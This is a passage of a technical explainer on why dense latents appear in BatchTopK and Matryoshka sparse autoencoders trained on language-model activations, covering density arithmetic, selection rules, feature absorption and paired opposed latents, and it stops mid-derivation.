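# Persistent dense latents in BatchTopK and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, and why they appear

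## What a sparse autoencoder does and what counts as a dense latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned parts. The SAE's hidden units, called latents, supply those parts, and the method depends on each latent being inactive most of the time. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces SAEs to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and notes that by mid-2024 researchers had applied them to models with billions of parameters.

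Trained SAEs contain thousands of rarely active latents, but also some dense latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tracked the number of dense latents while training several SAEs. The number levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so more training does not remove them. Researchers disagree about why dense latents appear, particularly whether they come from a flaw in the SAE method or reflect a property of the model.

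### The residual stream and the hope of sparsity

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For every token it keeps a vector of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of the work on dense latents, the vector has 2,304 numbers. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. Earlier layers pass information to later ones only through it, and the model predicts the next token from its final value.

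Individual coordinates of a network's activations are usually a poor guide to what it represents. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. The directions cannot all be perpendicular because there are more of them than dimensions, so features interfere with one another. The interference stays tolerable if only a few features are present at a time.

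This leads to a picture of an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length one, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The hope is that nearly all of the $f_i$ are zero on any given token and that the few that are not correspond to something a person can name. Sometimes this works out very well. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active.

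This picture assumes that activations are sums of directions and, separately, that each direction is rarely in use. The equation does not require the second assumption. A quantity that the model uses on every token could have its own direction, but that direction would not be sparse.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. For an activation with $n$ coordinates and a dictionary of $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$, it computes

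$$z_i = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i, \qquad \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(z_1, \ldots, z_M), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

For each latent $i$, the encoder takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with the latent's encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ and adds a bias $a_i$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of these values to zero and leaves the rest positive. The decoder multiplies each positive value by its latent's decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, then sums the results and the decoder bias $\mathbf{b}$. A latent's encoder and decoder vectors can differ, because detecting a direction among many overlapping ones is a different task from adding that direction to the reconstruction.

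Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) ,$$

where the squared error measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation, $S$ penalises codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Some designs add an auxiliary term to revive unused latents.

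SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the activation strengths. A strongly active latent therefore adds more to the penalty than a weakly active one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, in which every latent has its own learned threshold and $S$ is the number of active latents. Each active latent then adds $\lambda$ to the loss, whatever its strength. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, because $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest numbers on each token. BatchTopK, as *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it, keeps the $B \cdot k$ largest across a batch of $B$ inputs, so $k$ is the average number kept per input. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the input from the first part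 of its dictionary alone.

The squared error weights every direction by how much the activations vary along it. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in the middle layers of ten language models, a single direction carries between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Their TopK SAEs on one of these models, Qwen-2.5-7B, explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A latent that helps reconstruct a large component of the activations can therefore lower the loss a great deal, whether or not people can interpret it.

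### Activation density and the number of active places

The activation density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which its value is not zero:

$$p_i = \Pr\big(f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0\big).$$

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The two are tied together. On a single token, the number of active latents is a sum of $M$ terms, one per latent, each equal to 1 if the latent is active and 0 if not. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of the $i$-th term is $p_i$, so

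$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i .$$

This holds exactly, however strongly the latents are correlated, so the mean density is $L_0/M$. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 40, that is 0.0024, or about one token in 410. SAEs of about this size and sparsity are used in practice. For example, *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B as baselines, with about 16,000 latents and $k$ as low as 40. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a larger BatchTopK SAE, with 65,536 latents and $k = 160$, which has the same mean density. The paper points out that a typical latent is therefore active on fewer than one token in a 32-token passage.

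Now suppose 50 of the 16,384 latents have a density of 0.2. Each would be active on about six tokens in the same passage.

| Group | Latents | Density | Active places per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense latents | 50 | 0.2 each | 10 |
| All other latents | 16,334 | 0.0018 on average | 30 |
| Whole dictionary | 16,384 | 0.0024 on average | 40 |

So 0.3% of the dictionary takes a quarter of the active slots. The identity also means that a target for L0 constrains the sum of the densities but not their distribution. For example, one latent of density 0.2 uses as much of the L0 budget as 82 latents of average density.

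### Where the line falls

Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if its density exceeds 0.1. Most of the literature uses the same threshold, though sometimes with a different term. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, for instance, uses "high frequency latents" for latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

The 0.1 threshold is a convention, and changing it can change the result of a comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted latents above two cut-offs in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents above 10% than Gated SAEs, an older design with an L1 penalty. Above 1%, the Gated SAEs had about as many as the JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high. Sun and colleagues switch to 0.2 when they compare layers, because the pattern is clearer at that threshold. How far a fixed cut-off lies above the mean density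 also depends on the SAE's sparsity. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 40, a density of 0.1 is 41 times the mean. The baselines in *Shaped SAEs* span a factor of 16 in sparsity, and for the least sparse, with $k = 640$, a density of 0.1 is only two and a half times the mean.

Dead latents, at the opposite extreme, are almost never active; Rajamanoharan and colleagues set the threshold at one token in ten million. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that they are hard to recover because a latent that has stopped being active gets little opportunity to learn. A dead latent wastes a slot in the dictionary but takes no active places, which is nearly the reverse of the harm a dense latent does. Dead latents have had more attention. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) remarks that earlier work discussed them without mentioning unusually active latents,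 and lists some of the latter with densities above 90%. The term "high density" can mislead in older work. Bricken and colleagues used it for a cluster of latents centred near a density of 0.00001, which was high only compared with a second cluster around one in ten million. Almost all the latents in the "high density cluster" were interpretable.

A dense latent is a single SAE unit that is active on many tokens. The word "dense" also has an unrelated use in linear algebra, where it describes a vector with mostly nonzero coordinates. A residual-stream vector is dense in this sense on every token, and would be even if it were a sum of three rare features.

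What a dense latent adds to the reconstruction, beyond what the decoder bias $\mathbf{b}$ could supply, must vary from token to token. If a latent were active on every token with the same strength $c$, it would always contribute the same vector, $c\,\mathbf{d}_i$. One could add that vector to the bias, delete the latent, and get identical reconstructions with one more active place free on each token. Bricken and colleagues initialize the bias to the geometric median of the data, a kind of central point, and subtract it from the input before encoding, so the bias supplies a constant offset from the start of training. The separation between dense latents and the bias is less clean in trained SAEs. In the JumpReLU SAEs that Sun and colleagues examined, one group of very frequently active latents has decoder vectors that lie close to the line of the decoder bias. These latents need not be constant,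 since their activations can vary in size along that line, but the alignment suggests that some dense latents have a role similar to that of the bias.

### Why dense latents trouble an interpreter

Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. The common feature is obvious for the Arabic-script latent, but the top passages for dense latents often share no evident meaning. Sun and colleagues had a language model explain one dense latent from sets of passages. It gave specific explanations, such as a particular series of novels, when the passages came from a single document, but used vague phrases like "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" when they came from different documents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also report that the latents that activate very frequently in their JumpReLU SAEs tend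 to be less interpretable than the rest, although their interpretability improves as the SAE becomes sparser.

Even a few unreadable latents among sixteen thousand can make a model harder to interpret. Someone who wants to understand what the model is doing on a particular token looks only at the 40 or so latents active on that token, and in the example above ten of those are dense.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argue that the standard practice of averaging interpretability over uniformly sampled latents is misleading, because it does not penalise an SAE for latents that are both frequent and hard to interpret. In the worked example, a uniform sample of 1,000 latents would contain about three dense ones, which would hardly change the average. Smith and colleagues also explore weighting each latent by its frequency, which in this example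 would give the dense ones a quarter of the total weight. Goodfire, an interpretability company, explains in *understanding and steering llama 3* that it kept using an L1 penalty, although newer designs score better on some measures, partly because TopK and JumpReLU SAEs appear to have some very high-frequency features.

### Four explanations

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks whether an SAE's strange behavior comes from the network or from the SAE itself. The literature contains four answers to this question for dense latents.

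- On the dense-signal explanation, which Sun and colleagues defend, dense latents appear because the model itself carries signals that are present on most tokens.
- On the low-rank explanation, the hypothesis of Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, they appear because activations contain a compact component, of few dimensions, that is unsuited to sparse coding.
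- On the feature-mixing explanation, they appear because the SAE merges several correlated sparse features into one latent.
- On the training-rule explanation, they appear because the loss or the selection rule puts no separate charge on a latent for being active often.

These explanations are not mutually exclusive. A signal that is present on most tokens may also occupy only a few dimensions, and a training rule that doesn't penalize frequent activation may make it easier for the SAE to give that signal its own latent. The dense latents in one SAE can also have different origins. Sun and colleagues argue that dense latents generally reflect dense signals, but they suspect that some of the latents they could not identify are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

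## How BatchTopK and Matryoshka training leave room for dense latents

BatchTopK and Matryoshka training both limit how many latents are active in total, but neither includes a penalty that grows faster than in proportion to how often a single latent is active. The training-rule explanation starts from this omission, which leaves room for dense latents. Whether an SAE learns any depends on what is in the activations.

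### Pooled selection

A TopK SAE gives every token exactly $k$ active latents, however much or little there is to represent. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this to an average. For a batch of $B$ tokens and a dictionary of $M$ latents, each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes $M$ values for each token. In current versions, such as the one in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a ReLU then sets negative values to zero.
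2. BatchTopK pools all $B \cdot M$ values, keeps the $B \cdot k$ largest and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder reconstructs each token from the values that remain.

Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens. In one of their settings, with $k = 32$ and 12,288 latents, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 activations per batch, an average of about 11 per latent. The rule sets no limit for individual latents, so one latent could be active on all 4,096 tokens.

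A batch of four tokens with $k = 1$ and three latents shows what happens:

| Token | A | B | C | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 4.5 | A and C |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | A |

The four largest values are 6, 5, 5 and 4.5. Latent A takes three of the four places, so its density in this batch is 0.75. Token 3 has two active latents. Token 2 has none, because its largest value, 4, is just below the top four, so the SAE reconstructs that token from the decoder bias alone. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ would keep A on all four tokens, so pooling does not explain why A is frequent here.

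The number of active latents per token does vary in trained SAEs. In one BatchTopK SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found that it ranged from one to more than 80. The lowest counts came mostly from the beginning-of-text token, which carries little information.

### What an active place is worth

Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the part of a token's activation that the bias and the other active latents leave unexplained, and let $\mathbf{d}$ be a decoder vector of length one. Adding $f\mathbf{d}$ to the reconstruction changes the squared error from $\|\mathbf{r}\|^2$ to

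$$\|\mathbf{r} - f\mathbf{d}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 - 2f(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r}) + f^2 .$$

If the encoder estimates the missing component correctly, then $f = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r} = a$, and the squared error falls by $a^2$. If the three decoder vectors in the table are perpendicular, the four values that BatchTopK keeps reduce the total squared error by $36 + 25 + 25 + 20.25 = 106.25$, whereas the four that TopK would keep reduce it by 102.

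Under these assumptions, BatchTopK keeps a value only if it reduces the error by more than a threshold shared across the batch. *Priors in Time* (2025) writes the sparsity limit as a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which is the amount by which one more active latent would reduce the error. TopK has a separate multiplier for every token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. In the example, BatchTopK's multiplier lies between 16, the error reduction from the largest rejected value, and 20.25, the reduction from the smallest value kept.

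If a latent has density $p$ and its squared activation averages $q$ when it is active, then over $N$ tokens it uses $Np$ places and removes $Npq$ of squared error, or $q$ per place. The error removed per place does not depend on density, which is the core of the training-rule explanation. A latent active on 30% of tokens removes as much squared error per place as one active on 0.03%, provided that their activations are equally large.

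Frequency even helps in one respect, because a dictionary has a limited number of latents and the total saving from each one, $Npq$, grows with its density. Representing a direction used on 20% of tokens therefore saves a hundred times as much as representing an equally strong direction used on 0.2%.

The decoder bias reduces the benefit of dense latents. Latent A hardly varies, and if the bias supplied 5 along A's direction, the amounts left for the latent to explain would be 0, −1, 1 and 0. A would then win at most one place, and token 2 would get both B and C. More generally, suppose a signal has strength $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens and is absent on the rest. The bias alone does best by supplying the average, $pa$, which leaves an error of $p(1-p)a^2$ per token. A latent for the signal removes this error using $p$ places per token, so each place removes $(1-p)a^2$. At a density of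 0.2, that is still 80% of what each place would remove for a very rare latent of the same strength. If a signal is present on more than half of tokens, putting it into the bias and using a latent for its absence takes fewer places.

The variation that makes a dense latent worth its places has to come from the activations, which makes the training-rule explanation more similar to the dense-signal and low-rank explanations. The arithmetic simplifies a real SAE, where decoder vectors overlap. The selection step compares only the sizes of latent activations, so it can keep a large one even when another latent has already supplied the same component. Tokens with longer activation vectors can also take up more of the shared places.

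Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, criticize BatchTopK for nearly the opposite reason. They describe an "activation lottery", in which rare but very strong activations push out moderate ones that occur often. This is consistent with the derivation, because a latent whose values always fall below the cut-off is never active, however often its feature is present. Their alternative scores every latent across the batch, keeps the $k\ell$ highest-scoring latents, and runs BatchTopK on those. On the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, two of their scoring methods produced two to three times as many latents with density above 10% as BatchTopK.

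Some of that increase follows from the size of the pool. If $k\ell$ latents share $k$ places per token, their mean density within the batch is $1/\ell$, which is 0.2 for $\ell = 5$. Reconstruction was also worse at $\ell = 5$, with 4.7% of the variance unexplained, against 2.5% for BatchTopK. The paper's illustration of its scoring wrongly ranks a latent with strength 10 on half of the samples above one with strength 100 on 5% of them, although the second has the larger L2 norm. Still, the experiment shows that other selection rules can produce many more dense latents than BatchTopK.

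### Dead latents and the threshold after training

Latent B is not selected in the example. If this continued, B would get no training signal from the reconstruction error, so BatchTopK adds an auxiliary loss, adopted from TopK SAEs. It computes the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ left by the active latents, reconstructs it as $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ from the strongest dead latents (usually 512), and adds $\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2$ to the loss with a small weight, usually 1/32. Training therefore corrects for latents whose density is close to zero but has no similar correction for latents whose density is high.

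During training, whether a value survives depends on the other tokens in the batch. That would be awkward in use, so Bussmann and colleagues replace the selection with a fixed threshold once training is over:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{\,z_{i}(\mathbf{x}) : z_{i}(\mathbf{x}) > 0\,\}\big],$$

where the $z_i(\mathbf{x})$ are the values left after selection. In the example batch the minimum is 4.5. From then on latents no longer compete, and the density of latent $i$ is simply the probability that its encoder output exceeds $\theta$. A latent is dense if that happens on more than a tenth of tokens.

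All latents share this threshold, whereas a JumpReLU SAE learns one for each latent. The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* argues that JumpReLU should therefore be better in theory when latents need different thresholds. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared the two designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They behaved alike at low L0. At high L0, the BatchTopK SAEs had more overlap between their decoder vectors and did worse at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a given concept. The paper suggests that the separate thresholds may help JumpReLU there.

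But a shared threshold cannot be the main reason for dense latents. The dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied in most detail came from JumpReLU SAEs, where each latent has its own threshold and could have fired less often by learning a higher one.

### How the other rules charge for activity

For a single component of size $a$ that nothing else explains, the four common rules compare as follows.

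| Rule | Charge for one active latent | The component stays active if | Average charge per token at density $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | $\lambda$ times its strength | $a > \lambda/2$ | $\lambda p$ times its mean strength |
| JumpReLU | $\lambda$ | $a > \sqrt{\lambda}$ | $\lambda p$ |
| TopK | one of the token's $k$ places | it is among the token's $k$ largest | $p$ places |
| BatchTopK | one of the batch's $Bk$ places | it is among the batch's $Bk$ largest | $p$ places |

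The conditions for L1 and JumpReLU come from minimising the squared error plus the penalty. Under L1 the best activation is $a - \lambda/2$, so the penalty also shrinks every activation it doesn't set to zero.

In every row, the penalty on a latent is proportional to its density. If a latent activates twice as often at the same strength, its penalty and its benefit both double, so the balance between them stays the same. Only a penalty that grows faster than density, like the frequency penalty that Smith and colleagues tried, would change that balance.

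The L1 penalty does affect dense latents in another way. Latent activations cannot be negative, so one latent can follow a signal both up and down only if it has a positive offset. Latent A, for example, usefully varies by one unit either side of 5, but L1 also penalizes the offset of 5 on every token. The other three rules do not penalize an activation of 5 more than an activation of 1, so the offset adds no penalty.

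This would help explain why Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted fewer dense latents in Gated SAEs, which have an L1 penalty. But Gated SAEs also differ from the other designs in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. In a discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 would get rid of the high-frequency latents, but said the team had not checked.

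### Nested reconstruction in Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE keeps the encoder and the selection step but changes which errors count. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of prefix sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \cdots < m_n$, the last of which is the full dictionary, and add up one reconstruction error for each:

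$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \Big(\mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big) \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

Their main SAEs, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, have prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The published code runs BatchTopK once over the whole dictionary, so latents in the first prefix have no reserved places and compete with all the others for selection. The code then starts from the bias, adds the contribution of one group of latents at a time, and records the error after each addition.

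This loss encourages frequent latents at the start of the dictionary in two ways. First, it counts the same activation several times. A latent among the first 2,048 enters all five reconstructions, so an activation of size $a$ along an otherwise unexplained direction lowers the loss by $5a^2$, compared with $a^2$ for a latent in the last group. Moving a feature from the last group to the first therefore lowers the loss by a further $4pq$ per token. With $q = 25$, that is 20 for a feature of density 0.2 and only 0.2 for a feature of density 0.002. The first prefix holds only 2,048 features, and the loss is lowest if they are the ones with the largest $pq$. At equal strength, those are the most frequent features.

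The other pressure comes from tokens on which no first-prefix latent is active. The first reconstruction of such a token is just the bias, so the first error term includes the token's full squared distance from the bias. If only latents from the last group are active, four of the five error terms include this full squared distance. The SAE can greatly lower its loss by having at least one first-prefix latent active on nearly every token.

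The nested loss favours frequent latents, but at the usual prefix sizes it does not force dense ones. If every token activates at least one of the $m_1$ latents in the first prefix, their densities add up to at least 1, so their mean density is at least $1/m_1$. For $m_1 = 2{,}048$ that minimum is about 0.0005, which a set of rare latents could meet. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a first prefix of 128 latents, which raises the minimum to about 0.008. Covering every token would require a mean density of 0.1 or more only if the prefix had ten latents or fewer.

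Measurements agree about the direction of the effect. Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and found that early latents were active more often. They also give the average number of active latents in each prefix, from which the mean density of each group follows:

| Latents | Active places per token | Mean density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,304 | 22 | 0.0095 |
| 2,305 to 4,608 | 3 | 0.0013 |
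| 4,609 to 9,216 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| 9,217 to 18,432 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 18,433 to 36,864 | 3 | 0.0002 |

The first 6% of the dictionary accounts for 69% of active latents, but the mean density of these latents is about a tenth of the threshold for a dense latent. The table shows that the nested loss sorts frequent latents to the front. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly says that training encourages early latents to capture "broad, high-frequency features". The table doesn't show that Matryoshka training creates frequent latents, because an ordinary SAE also has them, scattered through its dictionary.

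The auxiliary loss may add to this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the standard version trains every dead latent on the error of the full SAE, although the first prefix leaves a much larger error. They instead compute a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix, which left fewer dead latents on artificial data, especially at low L0. A revived early latent then learns from the entire error of the first prefix, which is likely to include large components that many tokens share. This last step is an inference that their experiment does not test.

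### Feature absorption

Matryoshka training was designed to prevent feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general latent should cover, so the general latent fires too rarely. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes this fault and reports it in every language-model SAE tested.

Their main example comes from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with 16,000 latents. One latent is active on most tokens that start with S, but on "short" a different latent, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. The second latent's decoder vector has only about a fifth of the first latent's cosine similarity to the "starts with S" direction, but its activation on this token is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing the second latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter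 of "short". Removing only the part of it outside the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

A short proof in the paper shows why a sparsity penalty produces this. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction of a general feature and $\mathbf{c}$ that of a specific one that occurs only together with it, both of length one and perpendicular. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. When both features are present, the general latent has activation $1 - \delta$, and the specific latent has activation 1 and decoder vector $\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{g}$. The reconstruction is

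$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{g} + (\mathbf{c} + \delta\,\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{c},$$

which is perfect for any $\delta$. The expected sum of activations is $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$, where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability of the general one alone. It falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so the L1 penalty favours complete absorption. Under a rule that counts places, complete absorption frees one place whenever both features are present.

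Absorption lowers the density of the general latent from $p_{11} + p_{10}$ to $p_{10}$. In the paper's toy model, the general feature is present on 25% of samples and the specific one on 5%, so the general latent's density falls from 0.25 to 0.20. A general feature with many specific cases can lose much more. Sparsity pressure therefore reduces the density of some frequent latents, which is evidence against any claim that SAE training simply favours them.

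The nested loss removes most of the gain from absorption. Suppose the general latent is in the first prefix, the specific one is in a later group, and $n'$ of the reconstructions include only the general latent. When both features are present, each of these reconstructions misses $\delta\mathbf{g}$, which adds $\delta^2$ to the squared error. Adding these terms to the calculation of Chanin and colleagues, and counting the L1 penalty once, moves the minimum of the loss from $\delta = 1$ to $\delta = \lambda/(2n')$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a single such reconstruction, $\delta$ is 0.05, so the general latent stays active at close to full strength on nearly all inputs that contain its feature.

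In SAEs with an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate on the first-letter task of 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Matryoshka's reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%. Absorption got worse again when they weighted each error term by the number of latents it added, which reduces the influence of the early prefixes. This supports the idea that the early terms are responsible for the lower absorption. The rates do not translate directly into densities, because the task counts words from the model's vocabulary and ignores how often each occurs in text.

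### What the smallest prefix learns

A general latent that keeps all its cases can be far more frequent than any of the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a model in which this can be worked out. It has a parent direction $\mathbf{v}$ and $K$ children, $\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{v} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}_i$, where the $\mathbf{r}_i$ are perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ and to one another and all have length one. Each child is present independently with probability $p$. If $k$ of them are present, forming a set $S$, the activation is

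$$\mathbf{x} = k\,\mathbf{v} + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{r}_i .$$

(Here $k$ counts the children present and is unrelated to the $k$ in TopK.) They take the smallest prefix to be a single latent. If it learns $\mathbf{v}$, later latents only have to add the differences between children, and each later latent is worth activating if the reconstruction error it removes, $\alpha^2$, exceeds the sparsity penalty $\lambda$.

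Zhang and colleagues present the first latent's alignment with the parent as a conditional result. They note that the average activation is $Kp\,\mathbf{v} + \alpha p \sum_i \mathbf{r}_i$, which does not point exactly along the parent, so the conclusion needs a further assumption about centring, symmetry or the optimisation.

In this model, the single direction that minimises squared error is the average of the children, $\mathbf{v} + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_i \mathbf{r}_i$, because the activation moves along that line as the number of children present changes. Its cosine similarity with the parent is $1/\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2/K}$. With eight children and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, that is 0.985, an angle of ten degrees. Subtracting the mean from the data does not remove this misalignment, since the number of children still varies along the same line. The first latent therefore learns nearly the parent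 direction, with a small contribution from every child.

Such a latent is useful whenever at least one child is present, which has probability $1 - (1-p)^K$. For eight children that are each present on 2% of tokens, this is 0.15. A latent that represents what several sparse features share can therefore be dense even though each feature is well below the density threshold. The model is much simpler than a real SAE, where the smallest prefix has thousands of latents for many families of features. A prefix that is too small for its features can also mix correlated features that have no common parent, a problem known as feature hedging.

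*HiPACE* uses the word "absorption" to mean that a shared parent latent replaces its children, which is almost the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe. When Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka training reduces absorption, they mean that general latents no longer have gaps.

### Wanted and unexplained frequent latents

Defining dense latents by frequency alone groups together two very different cases. A latent for punctuation marks, or for words starting with a common letter, may be frequent because its feature is frequent. A person can state the rule for such a latent and check which tokens should activate it. If Matryoshka training makes the latent active on tokens it used to miss, its density rises and it tracks the feature more reliably. In the other case, nobody can state a rule that predicts when the latent is active, and these are the dense latents that trouble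 interpreters.

A Matryoshka SAE could therefore have more latents above 0.1 than a BatchTopK SAE and still be easier to interpret. Comparing the two by their number of dense latents would treat frequent latents that the Matryoshka designers intended as defects. Average interpretability scores, which Bussmann and colleagues found to be about equal for the two designs, are also a poor test because a few dense latents hardly affect them. It would be more informative to examine the frequent latents one by one and measure how well a simple description of each predicts the tokens on which it is active.

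## Why one dense direction becomes two opposed latents

Most very dense latents come in pairs. For each one, the dictionary contains another latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measure this with a score for each latent $i$,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\big[\cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\cdot\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\big],$$

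where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. Neither cosine can be larger than 1 in size, so a score over 0.9 requires both to be larger than 0.9. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so scores this high do not arise by chance. Two almost identical latents would also get a high score, because the product of two positive cosines is positive. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that the score approaches 1 only when both cosines are close to −1.

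The score rises with density, and most latents with a density above 0.3 score over 0.9. Sun and colleagues saw the same trend in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and in a JumpReLU SAE on an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* adds that the two latents in a pair are never active on the same token. Another workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reports that a pair together reconstructs a specific direction in the residual stream.

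A pair that encodes a position along a single line would have these properties. Let $t = \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ be the position of a token's activation along the first latent's encoder vector. The first latent is active when $t$ is above an upper cut-off. Its partner computes $-t$, so it is active when $t$ is below a lower cut-off. Between the two cut-offs neither is active, and the decoder bias supplies the value.

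### Splitting a variable at its median

Dorrell derived when this split is optimal for the simplest input, a single number $x$ per token. Activations cannot be negative, and a unit-norm decoder vector can only be $+1$ or $-1$ in one dimension, so each latent either raises the reconstruction above the bias $b$ or lowers it below $b$. The loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty with weight $2\lambda$.

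As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the reconstruction becomes perfect, and the best code has the smallest average activation. With one latent in each direction, the total activation on a token is $|x - b|$, and its average is smallest when the bias $b$ is the median of the data. With a single upward latent, the SAE cannot represent any value below the bias, so the best bias is the minimum of the data.

Take five tokens with the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Two latents starting from a bias of 0 have an average total activation of $(2+1+0+1+2)/5 = 1.2$. One latent starting from −2 has an average of $(0+1+2+3+4)/5 = 2$, so the pair is cheaper. Now take the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3. The median is 0, which is also the minimum. One latent starting from 0 costs 0.8 on average, and a second latent would have nothing to represent. In general, a variable that is away from its minimum on more than half of tokens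 gets two opposed latents, and a sparser one gets a single latent. (The mirror image holds for a variable that is usually at its maximum.)

The threshold of one half also holds for a small positive $\lambda$. Suppose a fraction $q$ of tokens are at the minimum and the SAE has one upward latent. Raising the bias by $\varepsilon$ above the minimum lowers the L1 penalty by $2\lambda\varepsilon$ on each of the other tokens, because the latent has less to add. It also creates a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on the tokens at the minimum. The best compromise is

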